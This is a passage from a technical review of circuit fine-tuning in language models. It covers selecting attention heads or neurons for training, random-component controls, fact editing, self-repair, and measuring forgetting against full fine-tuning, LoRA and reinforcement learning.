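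They trained a LoRA adapter restricted to these heads with DPO, using human-written captions as the preferred answers and the model's own faulty captions as the rejected ones. Their random control is unusually strict because it has the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set. On 200 images, 10% of captions contained an invented object after training the selected heads, compared with 40% after training the random heads, which was no better than the original model.

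In most of the other studies, random components learned much of what the selected ones did, but here they learned almost nothing. The size of the effect is uncertain because, on a separate set of 400 images, the selected heads reduced the rate only from 37% to 26.5%, and chance can't easily explain the gap between 26.5% and 10%.

Training the selected heads on short human captions also cut the average length of the model's captions from 61 words to 28. Shorter captions leave less room for mistakes. The closest comparison at equal length comes from tests with different length limits, where the adapted model's captions averaged 45 words and the original's 49.5. About 22% of the adapted model's captions contained an invented object, compared with 28% of the original's. A second technique, which discouraged the model from naming objects when the selected heads paid little attention to the image,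 reduced the rate slightly further. With both techniques, the captions mentioned 70% of the objects present, down from 78%.

For robots, *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) selects attention heads by correlation instead. It trains the heads that represent two situations similarly when the situations call for similar movements.

### Does causal selection work better?

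One of these studies, *A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026), compares heads selected by causal effect with components selected by correlation, and selecting by correlation appears to work better. The researchers trained probes to recognise sycophantic answers in two Gemma 2 models. The probes read the output of sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero at any moment. The researchers then trained the roughly 3% of "neurons" to which the probe gave the most weight. These appear to be entries of the vector entering the MLP, not MLP neurons in the usual sense, so the training affects every neuron in the chosen layers. For comparison, they applied pinpoint tuning to 48 heads.

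The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that matched the user's stated opinion. The questions covered language research, politics and philosophy.

| Model and training | Language research | Politics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, none | 91.3 | 50.2 | 90.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, pinpoint tuning | 89.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, selected by probe | 50.0 | 79.6 | 50.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, none | 98.6 | 74.2 | 98.7 |
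| Gemma 2 9B, pinpoint tuning | 98.7 | 74.0 | 99.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, selected by probe | 83.4 | 86.1 | 60.8 |

Pinpoint tuning had almost no effect. Training the components selected by probe changed the models' answers a great deal, but it made both models more sycophantic about politics. On the other two topics, the smaller model scored about 50%, which is what it would get by choosing between two answers at random.

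The comparison also varies too many things at once to show which way of selecting components is better. Pinpoint tuning trained attention heads to handle an objection after the model had answered. The other method trained parts of the MLPs to resist opinions stated in the question, which is closer to what these tests measure. O'Brien and colleagues also didn't train random components for comparison.

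Yin and colleagues' comparison is much better controlled, but it only tests selecting heads by correlation and by trial runs. Scaling factors from a trial run beat probes by 1.5 points on average, and probes beat random heads by 2.5. Adding heads selected by path patching would show how causal selection ranks against these methods.

Chen, Zhu and Wang's method combines causal scores with trial runs by scoring components after a tiny trial run. This may be especially useful for a skill such as Welsh, where the original model has little worth patching.

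## When does it matter which components are trained?

In most of the experiments with a random control, training randomly chosen components gave much of the benefit of training the selected ones. A model with only two weights shows how this can happen. It computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

with w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0. The input (1, 1) should give 1, but the model gives 0.6.

A knockout test sets each weight to zero in turn. Zeroing w₁ lowers the output by 0.6 and zeroing w₂ changes nothing, so w₁ looks like the whole circuit. Activation patching and EAP-IG would give the same result, because w₂ adds zero to the output on every input. Even using a mask to find components worth doubling would miss w₂, because doubling its contribution would still add zero to the output.

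Training depends on the gradient. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is the error multiplied by that weight's input:

∂L/∂w₁ = (0.6 − 1) × 1 = −0.4

∂L/∂w₂ = (0.6 − 1) × 1 = −0.4

The two gradients are equal, and raising either w₁ to 1 or w₂ to 0.4 corrects the answer. A knockout measures what a component contributes now, while the gradient for its weights measures how much changing them would help. This may be why *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that gradient-based methods were better at predicting which components would matter after training.

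### Other tasks that use the same weights

Which weight we train matters when the model has other tasks. Suppose the input (0, 1) should give 0 and (1, 0) should give 0.6. The model gets both right before training.

| Weights trained | New w₁ and w₂ | Output for (1, 1), should be 1 | Output for (0, 1), should be 0 | Output for (1, 0), should be 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 and 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
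| w₁ only | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| w₂ only | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Training w₁ breaks the task that uses only x₁, and training w₂ breaks the one that uses only x₂. Forgetting depends on which other tasks share the trained part. A search based only on the target task cannot reveal this overlap, however accurate it is.

No values of w₁ and w₂ get all three answers right. Suppose the model also has a component w₃x₁x₂, which responds only when both inputs are present, and w₃ starts at 0. Raising w₃ to 0.4 corrects the first answer without changing the other two. Circuit fine-tuning would freeze this component because it contributes nothing before training, even though it is the best one to train.

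Some evidence suggests that sharing matters in language models too. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) studied unlearning, or training a model to lose specific knowledge. With the data and training methods held fixed, models whose representations overlapped less lost the unwanted knowledge with less damage to the rest of their knowledge. This held for all three unlearning methods tested.

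Measuring the overlap in advance is harder than in the toy model. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, measured how small weight changes affected a model's confidence in facts it was supposed to keep. Their estimates for new small changes correlated with the true effects at 0.97 or higher, but five predictions about forgetting over a whole training run failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had checked. Accurate sensitivities measured at the start of training can therefore still give wrong predictions about what the model will have forgotten by the end.

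### Editing a fact away from where it is stored

The best-known evidence against training a skill where the model computes it comes from research on editing facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 92%. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.1%. The researchers then restored the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the probability returned. The layers where this recovers the most probability appear to store the fact.

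They next used ROME, a method that changes one MLP matrix in one layer, to overwrite 652 facts with false ones at nine different layers. Edits generally did not work better in layers with a larger tracing effect, although they should have if the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

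These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. As in the toy model, the change could be made in many places. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some happen to do so.

Hase and colleagues also ran tests closer to circuit fine-tuning. They replaced ROME with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five, and they tried other goals, including making the model more confident of a fact it already knew. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. So the layer mattered, but tracing was a poor guide to the right one. They conclude that tracing finds where a model carries information, not where a change would work best.

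Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found something similar for truthfulness. They used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B. Adding a simple fixed vector to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while adding one to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like strong evidence that the selected heads matter for truthfulness.

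Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with small trained edits, using LoRA restricted to the chosen heads. Training the selected heads now worked about as well as training all the heads, but training random heads often worked just as well. They also trained 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these matched the result of training all the heads, and none of the five had scored well on the probes.

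The advantage of the selected heads came largely from the crude edit, so a weak training method may make location look more important than it is. This is a reason to be cautious about comparisons where random components received a poorly suited learning rate. However, the experiment measured how truthful and informative the answers were, so it concerns learning, not forgetting.

### Other components can compensate

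The backup heads in GPT-2 small are one case of a wider effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), disabling one attention layer made another layer compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads:

self-repair = change in the right answer's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

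If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Later parts of the model have made up for more than half of the missing 0.5, so a knockout test would measure less than half of the head's contribution.

Self-repair occurred in many later heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text, but it was erratic. The model might compensate almost fully for the loss of a head on one token and hardly at all on the next. Sometimes it overcompensated, so disabling a helpful head improved the prediction. A ranking of heads by knockout therefore depends on self-repair as well as on what each head does.

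Some of the compensating components may be spare copies of the circuit that would be equally good to train. But Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. In this part of the repair, no other component has taken over the head's job, so there is no backup to train.

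Compensation could also work against training. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the most likely token. If training makes a head raise the right answer's score more, the frozen MLPs might counteract the increase, and the head would have to change more to get the same result. Their experiments did not involve training, so this is a guess.

### Errors that begin outside the circuit

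Researchers usually search for circuits using examples the model gets right. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether such circuits also reproduce the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small picks the wrong name in about 1% of prompts like the one about Mary and John. The well-known 26-head circuit, run alone, repeated only 14% of the 225 such errors in a test set. It had only two names to choose from, so it got the other 86% right. In those cases, components outside the circuit caused the full model's error.

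The researchers restored heads at particular positions in the sentence until the enlarged circuit reproduced 75% of the errors. Adding random heads in the same pattern typically reproduced 29%. Of the 137 errors gained by restoring heads, 107 disappeared when the restored heads supplied information about a "snack" instead of the original object, such as a bone. Some heads outside the circuit pass on information about the object, which changes how heads inside the circuit affect the choice of name.

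Training the circuit could still work if its heads learned to ignore the object, but they would be correcting for a fault that begins outside the circuit.

The name task may be an extreme case. On multiple-choice science questions, the circuits for several models also reproduced the models' right answers better than their wrong ones. Much of that gap disappeared when the researchers compared right and wrong answers that the model was equally unsure of. A circuit only approximates the model, so it will often give a different answer when the model is unsure.

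There is also good evidence that strengthening reliable components can correct errors that others cause. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied how seven models close nested brackets in computer code. One attention head in CodeLlama-7B was right almost 100% of the time on its own, but the full model averaged 96% because less reliable heads and neurons outweighed its output. Rai and colleagues ranked components by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by between 1.1 and 2. This raised accuracy on some kinds of bracket from 0% to around 100% in some models, without harming their general coding ability. The same method raised arithmetic accuracy by up to 20 points.

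That experiment changed no weights, but it supports the basic idea of circuit fine-tuning better than many of the training studies do. A model can contain a good mechanism that has too little influence on the answer, and increasing that influence can be enough. The components were ranked by whether they were right on several versions of the task, rather than by how much performance dropped when they were knocked out.

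### Are skills different from facts?

Hase and colleagues studied facts, and their results may not apply to skills. A fact such as the location of the Space Needle concerns one subject, so a small change in almost any layer might override it. Addition has to work for every pair of numbers, and fewer parts of the model may be able to support that. Hase and colleagues also caution that their results cover short factual statements and may not extend to other knowledge or to larger models. The truthfulness result weakens this argument, because truthfulness is a general behaviour and random heads could still produce it.

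The choice of components to train affects how well a change generalizes. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), the researchers trained three models to associate athletes with the wrong sports. They compared two ways of selecting components, keeping the number of trainable parameters equal. Output tracing selects components by their effect on the final answer. The other method selects the MLP layers that look up the athlete's sport, which the researchers identified by training probes on every layer and choosing the layers where the sport suddenly became readable.

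Training the components chosen by output tracing often worked no better than training the whole model, which agrees with Hase and colleagues. Training the lookup layers worked better when the tests differed from the training prompts. On multiple-choice questions, models trained in those layers gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models trained elsewhere. The researchers also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. About 20% of the forgotten facts came back in models whose lookup layers had been trained, compared with as much as 63% after output tracing.

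Guo and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between looking up a fact and reporting it. Output tracing tends to select components that turn a stored sport into an answer. Training those components changes the answer to one kind of question, but the original sport remains in the residual stream, where other components can use it. In the toy model, this would be like correcting (1, 1) without correcting the related inputs that should change with it.

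The same distinction could matter for arithmetic, because the path patching that selected the 32 arithmetic heads is a form of output tracing. But Guo and colleagues replaced facts instead of improving a skill, and the advantage was small when they changed every athlete in one sport at once. Finding the lookup layers also took considerable manual analysis.

Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores anything, so researchers can only check one search method against another. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing which weights will hold some knowledge before training the model on it. Doing the same with a skill would let researchers test directly whether training those weights works better than training others.

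### Less forgetting from the location, or from a smaller change?

Models often forget less after circuit fine-tuning than after full fine-tuning, but perhaps only because circuit fine-tuning changes them less. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* calls it trivial that a model that changes less forgets less. The harder question is whether a method causes less forgetting for the same amount of learning.

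In the paper's first experiment, Llama 2 7B was trained on 20 billion tokens of code. Full fine-tuning then scored 26.3% on programming and 54.5% on general tests, while LoRA scored 22.4% and 61.7%, so LoRA learned less but also forgot less. With mathematical text, the best scores on word problems were 29.3% for full fine-tuning and 20.3% for LoRA, but general scores fell to about 61% for both, so LoRA learned less and barely reduced forgetting. In a third experiment, on programming questions with answers, high-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the new task and still forgot less. This is the only one of the three results in which learning less cannot explain LoRA's advantage.

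It is also unclear how to measure the size of a change. In the toy model, training w₁ alone moves one weight by 0.4. Training both weights moves each by 0.2, so the combined change has length √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. Freezing the other weight changes fewer weights but makes the overall change larger, because w₁ has to produce the whole effect by itself.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even when both did equally well on the new task. To find out why, they trained a small network to recognise clothes and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, then continued training it on the digits alone. Any even number counted as a correct answer for an even digit, so models could be equally accurate while giving different answers. They compared several measures, and the table shows how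 much of the variation in forgetting each one explained.

| Measure of change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities on the new task (KL divergence) | 96% |
| Weights, weighted by their importance to the old task | 58% |
| Internal activations | 52% to 55% |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 34% |

KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original's:

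KL = Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y) / π(y)]

where π₀(y) is the probability the original model gives to output y and π(y) is the trained model's probability. The researchers averaged this over inputs from the new task. In language models it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

They also worked out which correct answers for the digits were closest to what the network already predicted. Supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests the choice of training examples can protect other abilities without freezing any part of the network. The result also fits the experiments on word problems, where the choice of tokens mattered much more than the mask.

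But KL divergence on the new task can't fully explain forgetting when methods train different components. Every successful fix in the toy model moves the output for (1, 1) from 0.6 to 1, yet each damages the other tasks differently. Shenfeld and colleagues mainly varied the training method and its settings, not the components trained. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across models, methods and datasets, and a larger divergence didn't always come with more forgetting.

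*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the model's internal circuits instead. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to answer science questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of its original circuits than supervised fine-tuning did. The model also learned the new task more slowly with reinforcement learning, so it may again have kept more of its circuits partly because it learned less.

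The direction of a change matters as well as its size. In Su and Zhang's experiments, small changes along directions taken from the facts' gradients had predictable effects on those facts, while small changes in random directions had effects too small to distinguish from rounding errors.

The clearest evidence that forgetting depends on which parts of a model are trained comes from a study that has little to do with circuits. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of models while training them on new text. Forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings, the vectors that turn the final residual stream into a logit for each token. It mostly affected tokens that rarely appeared in the new text, while the new learning happened in other parts of the model. A one-line change to the optimiser removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of the eight set-ups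 tested, without reducing what the models learned. Training was unstable in the eighth.

Part of the advantage of circuit fine-tuning may come from leaving the output embeddings frozen. Training only attention heads does this whichever heads the researcher chooses, and so does standard LoRA on the attention matrices. Full fine-tuning normally changes the output embeddings, and that alone could cause more forgetting if the new data uses a narrow vocabulary, as a set of sums does.

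### How to compare the methods fairly

To test whether circuit fine-tuning reduces forgetting, researchers need to compare it with full fine-tuning at the same level of gain. Suppose full fine-tuning gains 12 points on arithmetic and loses 5 on general knowledge, while circuit fine-tuning gains 8 and loses 1. Full fine-tuning might also have lost only 1 point if it had stopped after gaining 8, so these results don't show that training only the circuit protects the model. A fair comparison requires training models with each method for different lengths of time and with different settings. Shenfeld and colleagues made this kind of comparison using dozens of models for each kind of training.

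Each method also needs its own learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) tested eight rates on school word problems. At the lowest rate, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.1% and ordinary LoRA scored 52.8%. Most of that lead came from LoRA-GA's much larger initial gradients, which compensate for a low rate. When each method used its best rate, ordinary LoRA outscored most variants. *Learning Rate Matters* retested ten LoRA methods and also concluded that badly chosen rates had created a false impression of progress.

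*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA generally caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, even when both methods fitted the new task equally well. But at high learning rates, LoRA caused more forgetting.

The random-component control should match the circuit layer by layer, as in the image-caption study, and have its own learning rate. It also matters whether the software limits the gradient or the final update, which are different operations because Adam adjusts for gradient size. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), this choice strongly affected how much a model retained.

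Even these controls don't account for the size of the change. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports this problem in its own results. Training on varied examples preserved more old facts than repeating one sentence, but it also changed the weights less. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) uses a control that could help. It tests the model after removing the main direction of each weight update, and compares this with removing a random change of the same size. For circuit fine-tuning, one could train either the circuit or a random set of heads to the same task score, then compare forgetting among runs with similar-sized weight changes and similar KL divergence.

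A practical comparison should also include replay, which mixes examples like the model's original training data into the new data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replay greatly reduces forgetting, and language models can generate suitable text when the original data is unavailable. Replay doesn't require finding a circuit, and it tests the old abilities directly during training. A circuit search on the new task can't show which old abilities use the same components.
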